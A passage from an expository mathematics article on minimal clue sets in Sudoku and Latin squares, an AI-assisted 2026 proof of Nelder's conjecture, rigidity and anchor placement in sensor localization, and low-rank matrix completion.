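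*Today in Sudoku*, from GMPuzzles, gives the number of known 17-clue puzzles as 49,158, only seven more than on Royle's list. Lin, Wu and Wei (2013) proved that part of the list is complete. They showed that no 17-clue puzzle has fewer than three clues in its top three rows, and that exactly 95 have three there, counting equivalent puzzles once. Royle's list already included all 95. A proof that the whole list is complete would also confirm the theorem independently, because a 16-clue puzzle could exist only if some grid had at least 65 puzzles on the list.

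## Smallest clue sets in Latin squares, and how typical solutions differ

The Sudoku search found the minimum number of clues for one board size and gave no formula for others. Latin squares exist in every size and have simpler rules, so they show how the minimum grows with the board. A Latin square *of order n* has n rows, n columns and n symbols, so a completed Sudoku is a Latin square of order 9 that also obeys the block rule.

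Nelder conjectured in 1979 that the smallest defining set over all Latin squares of order n has n²/4 entries, rounded down, according to Hatami and Qian's *Teaching dimension, VC dimension, and critical sets in Latin squares* (2016). That is about a quarter of the cells, or four at order 4, 20 at order 9 and 2,500 at order 100. By this count, Sudoku's block rule lowers the minimum at order 9 by only three clues, from 20 to 17. The conjecture remained open until October 2026, when a preprint offered a proof.

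### Two corners of an addition table

The *cyclic* square attains the conjectured minimum. It is the addition table of the numbers 0 to n − 1, with n subtracted from any sum of n or more. In the cyclic square of order 5 below, the six bold entries determine the other nineteen.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | **0** | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
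| Row 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| Row 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | **2** | **3** |

A solver can start at the top right. Row 0 has a 0 and a 1, and column 4 has a 2 and a 3, so the corner must be 4. The next cell to the left has 0, 1 and 4 in its row and 2 in its column, so it is 3, and the last gap in the row is 2. In row 1, the cell in column 4 now has a 1 in its row and 4, 2 and 3 in its column, so it is 0. The solver can fill the rest without guessing by working from right to left in each row, from the top row down.

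The same filling order works for every n if the clues form triangles in the same two corners. If k is n/2 rounded down, one triangle has 1 + 2 + … + k entries and the other has 1 + 2 + … + (n − k − 1). Together they have k(n − k) = ⌊n²/4⌋ entries. *Minimal and near-minimal critical sets in back-circulant latin squares* (Bate and van Rees, 2003) credits Nelder, Curran and van Rees, and Smetaniuk with showing between 1977 and 1979 that these triangles fix the square.

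Proving that no Latin square can be determined by fewer clues was much harder. For cyclic squares of even order, it is enough to count disjoint unavoidable sets, as for the 4 by 4 Sudoku. Any cell forms a rectangle with the cell n/2 rows below it, the cell n/2 columns to its right, and the fourth corner. These four cells hold only two symbols, and swapping them gives another Latin square. Such rectangles divide the board into n²/4 disjoint unavoidable sets, each of which must contain a clue.

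This argument fails for many other squares because their unavoidable sets are larger. In the cyclic square of order 11, every unavoidable set has at least ten cells, by a bound that Bean and Cavenagh quote. At most twelve disjoint sets of that size fit in 121 cells, so counting disjoint sets cannot prove a minimum above 12, while the conjecture gives 30. In a computation published in May 2026, Bean and Cavenagh placed the minimum for this square between 22 and 30.

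General lower bounds were weaker still. The simple argument that Sudoku needs at least eight clues also shows that every Latin square of order n needs at least n − 1. Cavenagh and Ramadurai (2016) proved in *On the distances between Latin squares and the smallest defining set size* that the minimum is at least a constant times n^(3/2). Their proof constructs an unavoidable set of at most 8√n cells in every Latin square. By comparison, swapping two rows, the obvious way to get a second square, changes 2n cells.

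Hatami and Qian then proved a lower bound of n²/10⁴ for sufficiently large n, so the minimum grows in proportion to the number of cells, as the conjecture predicted. But the bound is 2,500 times smaller than the conjectured value, and it exceeds the easy bound of n − 1 only for squares with about 10,000 rows or more. Computer searches had found the exact minimum up to order 8, and those values matched the conjecture.

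### Why the number of completions is even

*A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square* (Bean, 2026) proves the conjecture by proving a stronger statement, that any partly filled Latin square with fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋ entries has an even number of completions. If the entries come from an actual Latin square, there is at least one completion, so there must be at least two, and the entries cannot be a defining set. Bean had proposed the stronger statement as an open problem in a list published in 2005.

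A Latin square of order 3 whose only clue is a 0 in the top-left cell has four completions. The number must be even because the middle and bottom rows are both blank, so swapping them turns each completion into a different one. Bean's method doesn't need blank rows, but it is easiest to follow in this small case.

Give a letter to each pairing of a column with a symbol:

| | Symbol 0 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 2 |
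|---|---|---|---|
| Left column | p | q | r |
| Middle column | s | t | u |
| Right column | v | w | x |

In the top row, the middle and right columns still need a 1 and a 2 in some order. The expression *tx* + *uw* lists both possibilities. A blank row can hold the three symbols in six orders, which gives

*ptx* + *puw* + *qsx* + *quv* + *rsw* + *rtv*.

Multiplying the expressions for all three rows produces one term for every way of filling the rows separately. A filling is a Latin square only if no column contains the same symbol twice. The left column already contains a 0, so a valid term contains each of the eight letters from *q* to *x* exactly once, and no *p*. The number of completions is therefore the coefficient of *qrstuvwx* in the product.

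Only the parity of this coefficient matters, so we can simplify the product with two rules. We can drop any term in which a letter repeats, because it cannot contribute to *qrstuvwx*. We can also cancel equal terms in pairs, because a pair doesn't change the parity. Under these rules, the square of any expression without a constant term is zero. For example, in (*q* + *rs*)² = *q*² + 2*qrs* + *r*²*s*², the terms *q*² and *r*²*s*² repeat letters, and 2*qrs* is a pair of equal terms.

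The next step is to replace *p* by 1 + *p* in the table. The additional terms in the product all have fewer than eight letters, so the coefficient of *qrstuvwx* stays the same. Write *y* for 1 + *p*. Under the two rules *y*² = 1, so it is possible to divide by *y*, and this allows one step of the elimination that students use to solve linear equations. The result is a smaller table with four entries:

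- *T* = *t* + *yqs*
- *U* = *u* + *yrs*
- *W* = *w* + *yqv*
- *X* = *x* + *yrv*

In terms of these entries, the expression for each blank row becomes *y*(*TX* + *UW*). The expression for the top row becomes

*TX* + *UW* + *yrvT* + *yqsX* + *yqvU* + *yrsW*.

Every term in a blank row's expression now has two capital letters, and every term in the top row's has at least one, so each term of the full product has at least five. There are only four different capitals, so at least one must appear twice. None of the four has a constant term, so the square of the repeated capital is zero, and so is any term containing it. The whole product is therefore zero, which means the coefficient is even.

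For a square of order n, the table of letters has n² positions. Bean adds 1 to k of them, with no two in the same row or column, and carries out k elimination steps. This leaves a table with n − k rows and n − k columns. A row of the puzzle with b blank cells begins with products of b letters, and each elimination step reduces that number by at most one. If the puzzle has m entries, there are n² − m blank cells altogether. After k steps, the number W of entries that each term takes from the final table satisfies

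W ≥ n(n − k) − m.

If m is less than k(n − k), then

W > n(n − k) − k(n − k) = (n − k)²,

which is the number of positions in the final table. Some entry must therefore appear twice in every term, and everything cancels. The argument covers the most clues when k(n − k) is as large as possible. That happens when k is n/2 rounded down, which is why the theorem has a quarter in it.

The following examples from Bean's paper each have one entry fewer than ⌊n²/4⌋.

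| Order | Clues | Table entries each term needs | Positions in the final table | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 48 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 812 |
| 7 | 11 | 17 | 16 | 47,272 |

The order-5 example has one clue in every row, so it has no blank rows to swap. Moving all five clues into the top row changes the number of completions to 1,344, which is also even.

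The argument no longer applies with one more clue. If the order-3 puzzle also has a 1 in the bottom-right cell, each term needs only four capitals, which can all be different, and the puzzle has exactly one completion. These two clues are the corner triangles for order 3. The theorem also shows that every clue in the corner triangles is necessary at any order, since removing one leaves too few entries for a unique completion.

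### How far anyone has checked the proof

Bean states that AI systems generated much of the proof and of the paper's text. He worked from 11 to 13 October 2026 with OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. His first prompt asked for a proof of the conjecture or, failing that, a special case or a better bound. He supplied earlier papers, directed many rounds of revision and asked for simpler explanations. One version of the proof from the Codex sessions relied on an outside theorem in advanced algebra. When Bean asked for a proof without that algebra, Claude found the step of adding 1s and eliminating them.

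According to the paper's appendix, Claude's programs counted the completions of every partly filled square of orders 3, 4 and 5 with one entry fewer than the threshold. They also ran random tests at orders 6 and 7, tested the algebraic identities on random cases and recounted the examples. These checks could have exposed a false theorem, but they cannot prove it for every n. The AI reviews are weaker evidence than a referee's report because the systems that reviewed the proof had helped to write it.

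The preprint, dated 13 October 2026, is a first version that has not been through journal review. Its appendix mentions no formal verification in a proof assistant, and mathematicians have had little time to confirm or dispute the result. But the argument is short and uses only elimination, expansion of products and the fact that five items cannot fit in four places without two sharing a place. A reader can check each step by hand, which nobody can do for the Sudoku search.

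### Typical squares need more clues

The n²/4 theorem concerns the square of each order that needs the fewest clues. Most squares need more, even at small orders. At order 6 there are twelve types of Latin square, defined as for Sudoku but also allowing rows, columns and symbols to exchange roles. Bean and Cavenagh computed the size of the smallest defining set for each type.

| Size of smallest defining set | Number of types at order 6 |
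|---|---|
| 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 11 | 5 |
| 12 | 1 |

The cyclic type is the one that needs only nine clues. Bate and van Rees report a conjecture that the cyclic square is the only type to attain ⌊n²/4⌋ at any order. Earlier work had confirmed this up to order 7. Bean's proof does not settle the conjecture, because it gives a lower bound for all squares without identifying those that reach it.

A simple count shows that the difference is far greater on larger boards. Each set of clues determines at most one solution, so if there are more solutions than possible sets of m clues, some solutions need more than m clues. This also covers sets of fewer than m clues, since correct clues can be added until there are m.

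In ordinary Sudoku, there are about 1.88 × 10¹² ways to choose ten of the 81 cells and 9¹⁰, or about 3.49 × 10⁹, ways to fill them with digits. That makes about 6.55 × 10²¹ sets of ten clues, slightly fewer than the 6.67 × 10²¹ completed grids. Each set can fix at most one grid, so at least 1.8% of grids need eleven or more clues. There are only enough sets of nine clues for 1.5% of the grids.

The earlier argument about swapping two missing digits gave a lower minimum, eight clues, but it applied to every grid. The count shows that some grids need at least eleven, but gives no information about the grid that needs the fewest. It is also far from exact, since the computer search showed that every grid needs at least 17. The count assumes that each of the 6.55 × 10²¹ clue sets could identify a different grid, although most of them break a rule, have no solution or have many solutions.

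The count is much more informative for very large boards. In the general form of Sudoku, an N by N board is filled with N symbols, where N is a perfect square. Eppstein and Zhang use Peter Keevash's estimate that there are roughly (N/e³)^(N²) completed grids, where e³ is about 20. This is the number there would be if each cell could independently hold any of about N/20 symbols. A clue distinguishes between N symbols, and the choice of which cells to reveal contributes at most a factor of two per cell. Even the combined factor of 40 is small compared with N when N is huge. An average cell then carries nearly as much information as a clue can supply, so the clues must cover nearly all the cells.

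Eppstein and Zhang prove that nearly all large grids can have at most a fraction of order 1/log N of their cells blank and still have a unique solution. At most one grid in 2^(N²) is an exception. They wanted faster ways to solve Sudoku in the worst case, and a puzzle with few blank cells leaves less to search.

If we ignore terms that become negligible as N grows, the inequality in their proof gives no useful bound until N is about 80. It shows that half the cells are necessary when N is around 6,500, but doesn't show that nine tenths are necessary until N is around 10¹⁹. Smaller grids may need just as large a share, but this proof doesn't establish that.

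Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian, in *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square*, obtain a much sharper result for Latin squares by counting more carefully. They estimate how many partly filled tables obey the row and column rules, instead of counting every way to write symbols in m cells. They conclude that some squares of order n have no defining set smaller than

n² − (e + o(1))n^(5/3),

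where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. If we neglect that quantity, the largest share of cells that a puzzle for such a square can leave blank is e/n^(1/3). This is 27% at order 1,000 and 2.7% at order one million. A square of order 1,000 can thus need about 730,000 clues, while the cyclic square needs 250,000. The result disproved a conjecture by Cavenagh that half the cells are always enough.

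The theorem states only that such squares exist, but the counting argument behind it implies that they are typical. For any constant c above e, there are so few partial tables with n² − cn^(5/3) entries that they can identify only a vanishing share of all Latin squares as n grows.

Even the square that needs the most clues can have some cells left blank. Ghandehari and colleagues prove this by going through a square's cells in random order and keeping an entry only if the earlier ones do not already force it. They treat a cell as forced when every other symbol has already appeared in its row or column. Forced cells are rare at first and common near the end. On average, the procedure leaves at least (√π/2)n^(3/2) cells blank, so every square has some order that leaves at least that many. At order 1,000 that is about 28,000 cells, or 2.8% of the board. The lower bound would allow 27%, so the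 range for the true number is wide.

Counting proves that solutions needing many clues are common, but it doesn't produce an example. Eppstein and Zhang construct examples by packing small Latin squares into a Sudoku grid. For the ordinary board, they divide the nine digits into three groups of three and assign one group to each row of each block, so that in any vertical stack of three blocks, each group gets one row of three cells in every block. They fill those nine cells as a Latin square of order 3.

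The finished grid contains nine such squares with no cells in common. Like the nine-cell pattern of 1s, 2s and 3s shown earlier, each needs at least two clues, so the whole grid needs at least 18. The construction gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ grids, or one in 2.7 million of all possible grids. The same method produces a 16 by 16 grid that needs at least 80 clues. For that grid, Eppstein and Zhang use a Latin square of order 4 that needs five clues, one more than the cyclic square. Researchers conjecture that the fewest clues any 16 by 16 grid needs is 56.

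### What the teacher has to know

Learning theorists study the same numbers under the name *teaching dimension*. A hypothesis is one candidate for the truth, and a labelled example is a question together with its correct answer. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the smallest number of labelled examples that rules out all the others. The teaching dimension of a collection of hypotheses is the largest of these numbers, and the *minimum teaching dimension* is the smallest.

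For Latin squares, each hypothesis is a complete square, and a labelled example states whether a particular cell holds a particular symbol. Learning that a cell does not hold a symbol is never more useful than learning its true entry, so a best set of examples can consist entirely of ordinary clues. The teaching dimension of a square is therefore the size of its smallest defining set, which varies widely among squares of order n. The smallest value, called the minimum teaching dimension of the collection, is ⌊n²/4⌋ if Bean's proof is correct. The largest value, called the teaching dimension of the collection, approaches 100% of the n² cells as n grows.

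These numbers apply when a teacher who knows the whole solution, as a puzzle maker does, chooses which cells to reveal. Even then, finding the smallest set of cells can take a long search. Bate and van Rees generated and checked 763,565,303 candidates in about 16 hours of computing to find all the smallest critical sets of the cyclic square of order 7, which has only 49 cells. Someone who does not yet know the solution cannot carry out such a search.

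The definition also assumes that the student knows the rules, can work out all their consequences and infers nothing from the teacher's choice of examples. If teacher and student could agree on a code beforehand, the choice of cells would itself carry information. On the 4 by 4 Sudoku board, every grid ordinarily needs four clues, but two would be enough with a code. Each grid has 120 pairs of true clues, and no pair fits more than 72 of the 288 grids, so the teacher and student can reserve a different pair for every grid. A student with the list of reserved pairs could then identify the grid from its pair, even though many other grids fit the same two clues. Facts that come from measurement or from checking records follow no such code, so each one rules out only the solutions that contradict it.

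## Locating sensors from distances: rigidity and anchor nodes

In sensor localization, the known facts include measured distances between devices. Suppose an engineer scatters hundreds of small sensors through a building. Each can measure its distance to nearby sensors, but few can determine their own positions. Aspnes, Eren and colleagues (2004) explain in *A Theory of Network Localization* that satellite receivers are expensive, use power and need a clear view of the sky. The engineer therefore establishes the positions of a few devices, called anchors, and computes the others from the distances.

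A distance carries less information than the height comparisons discussed earlier. If one peak is 40 metres higher than another, we can work out either height from the other, but a device 40 metres from an anchor could be anywhere on a circle around the anchor.

### Why the plane needs three anchors

Knowing every distance between the devices is not enough to place them on a map, because the whole arrangement can slide in two independent directions, turn or flip over without changing any distance. One anchor stops the sliding, and a second stops the turning. Two maps still fit, each the mirror image of the other across the line through both anchors. A third anchor rules one out only if it lies off that line, so even a hundred anchors along a straight road would leave both maps possible.

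In d-dimensional space, a rigid network can slide in d independent directions and rotate in d(d − 1)/2 independent ways, so it has d(d + 1)/2 degrees of freedom: three in the plane and six in ordinary space. Ruling out reflections as well as these motions takes d + 1 anchors in *general position*, meaning that no flat subspace of dimension d − 1 contains them all. With only d anchors, the network could be reflected across such a subspace without moving any anchor. In ordinary space, the requirement is four anchors that do not lie in one plane.

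### Bending and folding

When some distances are missing, the shape may be uncertain. Suppose four devices are at the corners of a parallelogram, with A at (0, 0), B at (6, 0), C at (9, 4) and D at (3, 4). The sides AB and CD have length 6, and BC and AD have length 5. If the engineer measures only the sides, the shape can lean over like a frame of hinged rods. Measuring the diagonal BD, which also has length 5, prevents this. The arrangement is then *locally rigid*, meaning that the only continuous movements that preserve the measured distances move the whole arrangement without changing its shape.

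The five distances still allow a second shape, because they form two triangles that share the edge BD, and C can fold across that edge to (1.32, −1.76). C is then still 5 from B and 6 from D, but its distance from A falls from about 9.8 to 2.2. An arrangement is *globally rigid* if the measured distances allow only one shape. Measuring AC as well would make this one globally rigid.

C can change position while the other devices stay put, so C by itself is an unavoidable set, and so is A. The anchors must therefore include both A and C, and only two of the four possible sets of three anchors contain both.

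| Anchors | Possible positions of the fourth device |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | C at (9, 4) or (1.32, −1.76) |
| B, C, D | A at (0, 0) or (7.68, 5.76) |
| A, B, C | D at (3, 4) only |
| A, C, D | B at (6, 0) only |

The general theory assumes that positions are *generic*, meaning that no special algebraic relation holds between their coordinates. Randomly scattered devices have generic positions with probability one. *Rigidity of Graphs and Frameworks* (Cruickshank, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) states that, for generic positions, both kinds of rigidity depend only on which pairs of devices have a measured distance.

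### How many distances make a shape rigid

In the plane, n devices have 2n coordinates. Distances alone can't fix three degrees of freedom, two for shifting the whole arrangement and one for rotating it. Each distance removes at most one degree of freedom, so local rigidity needs at least 2n − 3 distances. For 100 devices, that is 197 of the 4,950 pairs.

The distances must also be in the right places. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (Singer and Cucuringu, 2009), which is mainly about the corresponding question for tables with missing entries, gives the example of four devices with all six distances between them and a fifth attached by a single distance. The total of seven equals 2 × 5 − 3, but the fifth device can still circle its neighbour because one of the six distances is redundant.

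A network of n devices in the plane is locally rigid exactly when it contains 2n − 3 distances with at most 2m − 3 of them within any group of m devices. Pollaczek-Geiringer proved this in 1927, but few people noticed until after Laman rediscovered it in 1970.

Linear algebra gives another test. Let device i have position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ. At that instant, the distance between devices i and j is constant only if

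(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) = 0,

so that neither approaches the other along the line between them. Each measured distance gives one such equation, and the coefficients form the *rigidity matrix*, with one row for each distance and two columns for each device. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most 2n − 3. A generic arrangement is locally rigid exactly when the rank reaches that number.

The four sides of the parallelogram give four independent equations. They allow C and D to move together with velocity (4, −3) while A and B stay still. The equation for BD rules out this motion, because (−3, 4) · (4, −3) is −24 instead of zero. Adding BD raises the rank to five, which equals 2 × 4 − 3.

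An engineer can run this test before knowing where any device is. Hendrickson observed that random positions give the same rank as the true ones with probability one. Since the equations are linear, the exchange property applies again. If we discard redundant distances from a locally rigid network until no redundant ones remain, we always end with 2n − 3 distances, whatever order we choose.

In three dimensions, the rank test works with 3n − 6 in place of 2n − 3, but the counting rule fails. For example, suppose two groups of five devices share two devices, and we know every distance within each group except the one between the shared pair. The eight devices have 18 known distances, which equals 3 × 8 − 6, and no smaller group has too many. Yet one group can still rotate relative to the other about the line through the shared pair. Nobody has found a counting rule that works in three dimensions.

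### When only one shape fits

Hendrickson proved that a generic network of four or more devices in the plane must meet two conditions to be globally rigid. It must be *3-connected*, which means it stays connected after the removal of any two devices. Otherwise, some pair of devices separates the network into parts, and one part can fold across the line through that pair, as C did. It must also be *redundantly rigid*, which means it stays locally rigid after the removal of any one distance.

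Two triangles joined corner to corner by three measured distances show why the second condition matters. The network has six devices and nine distances, and it is 3-connected and locally rigid. If we remove one of the joining distances, one triangle can swing relative to the other. The network eventually reaches a different shape in which the removed distance has its original value again, so both shapes fit all nine distances.

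In the plane, the two conditions are also sufficient. Jackson and Jordán (2008) describe their proof, which builds on a result of Connelly, in *Graph theoretic techniques in the analysis of uniquely localizable sensor networks*. They show that every globally rigid network can be built from four devices, with all six distances between them, using two kinds of step. The first adds a distance between two existing devices. The second removes the distance between two devices and adds a new device, with distances to those two and to a third. The second step adds one device and a net two distances, so the sparsest globally rigid networks of n devices have 2n − 2 distances. Fixing the shape of a network of 100 devices therefore takes at least 198 distances, and 198 are enough if they are well placed.

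Connelly showed that the corresponding conditions are not sufficient in three or more dimensions. A test that works in every dimension uses forces. Treat each measured distance as a spring that pulls or pushes with strength ωᵢⱼ, and require the forces on every device to balance:

∑ⱼ ωᵢⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ) = 0.

The *stress matrix* has −ωᵢⱼ in row i and column j for each measured pair, zero for each unmeasured pair, and diagonal entries that make every row sum to zero. Its rank is at most n − d − 1. Connelly proved that a generic arrangement is globally rigid if some choice of strengths gives the matrix rank n − d − 1. Gortler, Healy and Thurston, in *Characterizing Generic Global Rigidity*, proved the converse for networks of at least d + 2 devices.

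For the parallelogram with both diagonals, strengths of 1 on the sides and −1 on the diagonals balance at every corner. The rows of the stress matrix alternate between (1, −1, 1, −1) and its negative, so the matrix has rank 1, which equals 4 − 2 − 1. Without the diagonal AC, the forces balance only if every strength is zero. The rank is then 0, so the framework fails the test, which is correct because it can fold.

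The test works because any other arrangement with the same distances must balance under the same strengths. When the rank is n − d − 1, only stretched, sheared or flattened copies of the true arrangement do so, and the measured distances rule these out. Gortler and colleagues also prove that if a generic planar network is not globally rigid, it can move through three-dimensional space into a different flat shape without changing any measured distance, as when the triangle BCD swings over the edge BD.

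### From a shape to positions

The anchors' positions determine the distances between them, so Aspnes and colleagues add a link between every pair of anchors to the measured links. If the network has at least three anchors that do not all lie on one line, it has a unique solution in the plane exactly when the enlarged network is globally rigid. In the parallelogram, anchors at A and C supply the missing diagonal, while anchors at B and D supply only a distance that the engineer had already measured.

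Networks that allow *trilateration* are the easiest to solve. Suppose a device has measured its distances to three located devices that are not on one line. Circles around two of them, with the measured distances as radii, cross at two points, and the third distance determines which point is correct. The new device can then help to locate others. In a network of n devices, if every device after the first three has known distances to at least three earlier ones, this method finds all the positions in n − 3 steps. Such a network needs at least 3n − 6 known distances, or 294 for 100 devices, compared with 198 for the sparsest globally rigid network.

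A wheel-shaped network of n devices is globally rigid with only 2n − 2 known distances: those from the central device to every rim device, and those between neighbouring rim devices. With four or more devices on the rim, trilateration starting from the centre and two neighbouring rim devices cannot locate the next device, because it has known distances to only two located ones. That device has two possible positions, and each further device around the rim doubles the number of combinations. Only the distance between the last rim device and the first determines which combination is right. Finding the positions can therefore be hard even when the solution is unique.

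### How the number of anchors grows

When the measured distances alone make a network globally rigid, any three anchors that are not on a line are enough to locate every device, however large the network is. Jackson and Jordán proved that a network in the plane is globally rigid if it stays connected after the removal of any five devices. A large network in which every device has exactly four links, arranged at random, is almost certainly globally rigid too. Real sensors usually reach only nearby devices, though. If they are scattered at random, the average number of neighbours must grow roughly as the logarithm of the network's size, or some device is likely to have too few.

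*Sufficient conditions for the bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (Garamvölgyi, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem by Villányi that a network in three dimensions is locally rigid if it stays connected after any eleven devices are removed. By an earlier theorem, a network is globally rigid if it stays locally rigid after any one device is removed. Together, the theorems show that four anchors are enough to locate every device in a network of any size that stays connected after any twelve devices are removed.

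Sparse networks can need far more anchors. A device with fewer than three measured distances must be an anchor, because otherwise it could lie anywhere on a circle around its only neighbour, or on either side of the line through its two neighbours. A chain of 100 devices, each measured only to the next, therefore needs 100 anchors. If the links measured differences in height instead of distances, one anchor would be enough.

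Between these extremes, the number of anchors needed depends on how strongly the rigid parts are connected to each other. Suppose several groups of devices form a row, each group is globally rigid by itself, and every measured distance is between two devices in the same group.

| Devices shared by neighbouring groups | Anchors needed for k groups | Anchors needed for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3k | 60 |
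| one | k + 2 | 22 |
| two | 3, with at least one in each end group | 3 |
| three | any 3 not on a line | 3 |

When neighbouring groups in the row share one device, each middle group needs an anchor that it does not share, or it could fold across the line through its two shared devices. Each end group needs two unshared anchors. When neighbouring groups share two devices, the row is locally rigid but can still fold, and one unshared anchor at each end prevents this. If they share three devices, the row cannot fold.

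Distances between groups can also join them. *Characterizing globally linked pairs in graphs* (Jordán and Tanigawa, 2026) restates a theorem which implies that two rigid groups in the plane need four distances between separate pairs of devices to form one globally rigid network. With three distances, the combined network is only locally rigid, like the two joined triangles.

### Which devices the anchors reach

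An engineer who cannot move the anchors may want to know which devices they locate. The main result of Jordán and Tanigawa, a preprint from March 2026, answers this for generic networks in the plane and proves a conjecture from 2006. Start by adding links between all the anchors. Two links belong to the same *block* if some minimal redundant set contains both, where a minimal redundant set is one that has a redundant distance but loses all redundancy when any distance is removed. The six distances between four devices are an example. The anchors locate a device exactly when three conditions hold:

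- There are at least three anchors.
- One block contains the device and all the anchors.
- From the device to each anchor, the block has three routes that share no devices along the way.

A computer can check these conditions efficiently. Suppose all six distances among four devices a, b, c and d are measured, and the only other measured distances are from d to u and from u to v. Anchors at a, b and c locate d but not u or v. Jackson and Jordán note that locating all six devices takes four anchors, at u, v and two of a, b and c.

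The theorem identifies the devices that the anchors locate whatever the measured lengths are. Particular lengths can also locate other devices. In an example from Jackson and Jordán, a fold is impossible because it would move two devices so far apart that a third device, linked to both, could not be at its measured distance from each.

Missing measurements can help too. Suppose the sensors in the parallelogram record every distance up to 7 and none beyond. They don't record the true distance AC, which is about 9.8. In the folded shape, A and C would be only 2.2 apart and the sensors would have recorded that distance, so the missing measurement rules out the fold. *Distributed Localization of Wireless Sensor Network Using Communication Wheel* (2020) notes that such networks can have a unique solution without being globally rigid. Ruling out the fold this way requires knowing why the measurement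 is missing. If a wall between A and C could have blocked the signal, both shapes remain possible.

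## Recovering a low-rank matrix from randomly chosen entries

A film service keeps a table of ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most viewers have rated only a few films, and the service wants to predict the missing ratings. It can do so only if the ratings follow a pattern. Suppose each film contains some amount of action and some amount of romance, and each viewer multiplies these amounts by two personal weights and adds the results. Four viewers might then give these ratings:

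| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Dev | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Cara's ratings are twice Ben's minus Ann's, and Dev's are twice Ann's minus Ben's. This table, or matrix, therefore has only two independent rows, and its rank is 2. If we know all of Ann's and Ben's ratings, we can work out the rest of Cara's from two of hers. Her 9 and 0 for the first two films give the equations 3a + 6b = 9 and 6a + 3b = 0, where a and b are the weights on Ann's and Ben's ratings. The solution is a = −1 and b = 2, and the same weights give her other three ratings. Two of Dev's ratings are enough too, so fourteen known entries fix all twenty.

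The same reasoning works for any matrix with n₁ rows, n₂ columns and rank r. Describing r independent rows takes rn₂ numbers, and each of the other n₁ − r rows takes r weights. The matrix therefore has

rn₂ + r(n₁ − r) = r(n₁ + n₂ − r)

degrees of freedom. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5, this is 5,000 + 4,975 = 9,975 free numbers, just under 1% of the million entries. Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, note that with fewer known entries than this, infinitely many matrices of the same or lower rank can fit them, wherever the entries are.

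### Why the count is not enough

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with a 1 in the top-right corner and zeros everywhere else has rank 1, and rank-1 matrices of that size have 1,999 degrees of freedom. Changing any single entry in the top row or the last column leaves the rank at 1 or lower, so each of those 1,999 entries is an unavoidable set by itself and must be known. Together they are enough to recover the matrix, because every other row is a multiple of the top row, and its entry in the last column gives the multiple.

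Someone who knows where the 1 is can therefore fix the matrix with exactly 1,999 known entries. A random sample must include all but about 350 of the million entries to have an even chance of containing all 1,999. Candès and Recht (2008) began the mathematical study of this problem with *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*. They point out that a random 90% of the entries would contain only zeros one time in ten.

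To exclude such cases, they measure how evenly a matrix spreads its information. We can write any matrix of rank r as a sum of r layers,

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each layer multiplies a column pattern uₖ by a row pattern vₖ and a positive number σₖ, called a *singular value*. The squares of the numbers in each pattern add up to 1, and different column patterns are at right angles to one another, as are different row patterns. For an n by n matrix, the *coherence* of the column patterns is

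μ(U) = (n/r) × maxᵢ (uᵢ₁² + … + uᵢᵣ²),

where uᵢₖ is the number that pattern uₖ has in row i. The sum in brackets shows how much of the patterns lies in row i. Over all n rows these sums add up to r, so μ(U) is the largest sum divided by the average one. It ranges from 1, when all rows have equal shares, to n/r. The same formula applies to the row patterns, and μ₀ denotes the larger of the two values. A matrix is *incoherent* if μ₀ is small.

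| 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 1 | Largest uᵢ² | μ₀ |
|---|---|---|
| every entry is 1 | 1/1,000 | 1 |
| 1s in a 100 by 100 corner, zeros elsewhere | 1/100 | 10 |
| a single 1, zeros elsewhere | 1 | 1,000 |

Incoherence is an assumption about unobserved entries, so the sample alone can't confirm it. For example, a sample containing only zeros fits both the all-zero matrix and a matrix with a single 1 in an unobserved position.

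### Minimising the nuclear norm

The obvious way to fill in a matrix is to find the lowest-rank matrix that fits the known entries. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Candès and Tao wrote in 2009 that the known methods were impractical for matrices with as few as ten rows.

Candès and Recht instead minimise the *nuclear norm*, which is the sum of the singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The nuclear norm is *convex*, which means that the norm of the average of two matrices is never more than the average of their norms, so a search that keeps reducing it cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

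A small singular value adds its full size to the nuclear norm but almost nothing to a sum of squares. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore tends to make small singular values exactly zero, which lowers the rank. In a later version of their paper, Candès and Recht (2012) also give a geometric explanation. The matrices with nuclear norm at most 1 form a solid body whose extreme points are matrices of rank 1. If we inflate this body until it first touches the set of matrices that fit the known entries, it tends to touch at a low-rank matrix.

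Minimising the nuclear norm doesn't always give the matrix of lowest rank, even when there is only one. Take two small tables, each with one missing entry x:

- Table A has rows (4, 2) and (2, x), and has rank 1 only when x = 1.
- Table B has rows (1, 2) and (2, x), and has rank 1 only when x = 4.

| x | Nuclear norm of table A | Nuclear norm of table B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.66 | 4.12 |
| 1 | **5** | **4** |
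| 2 | 6 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |

The minimum, in bold, is at x = 1 for both tables. This is correct for table A but wrong for table B, where the missing entry is the largest. In both tables the three known entries and the rank determine x, so table B fails because of the method, not because it has too few known entries.

### How the proof works

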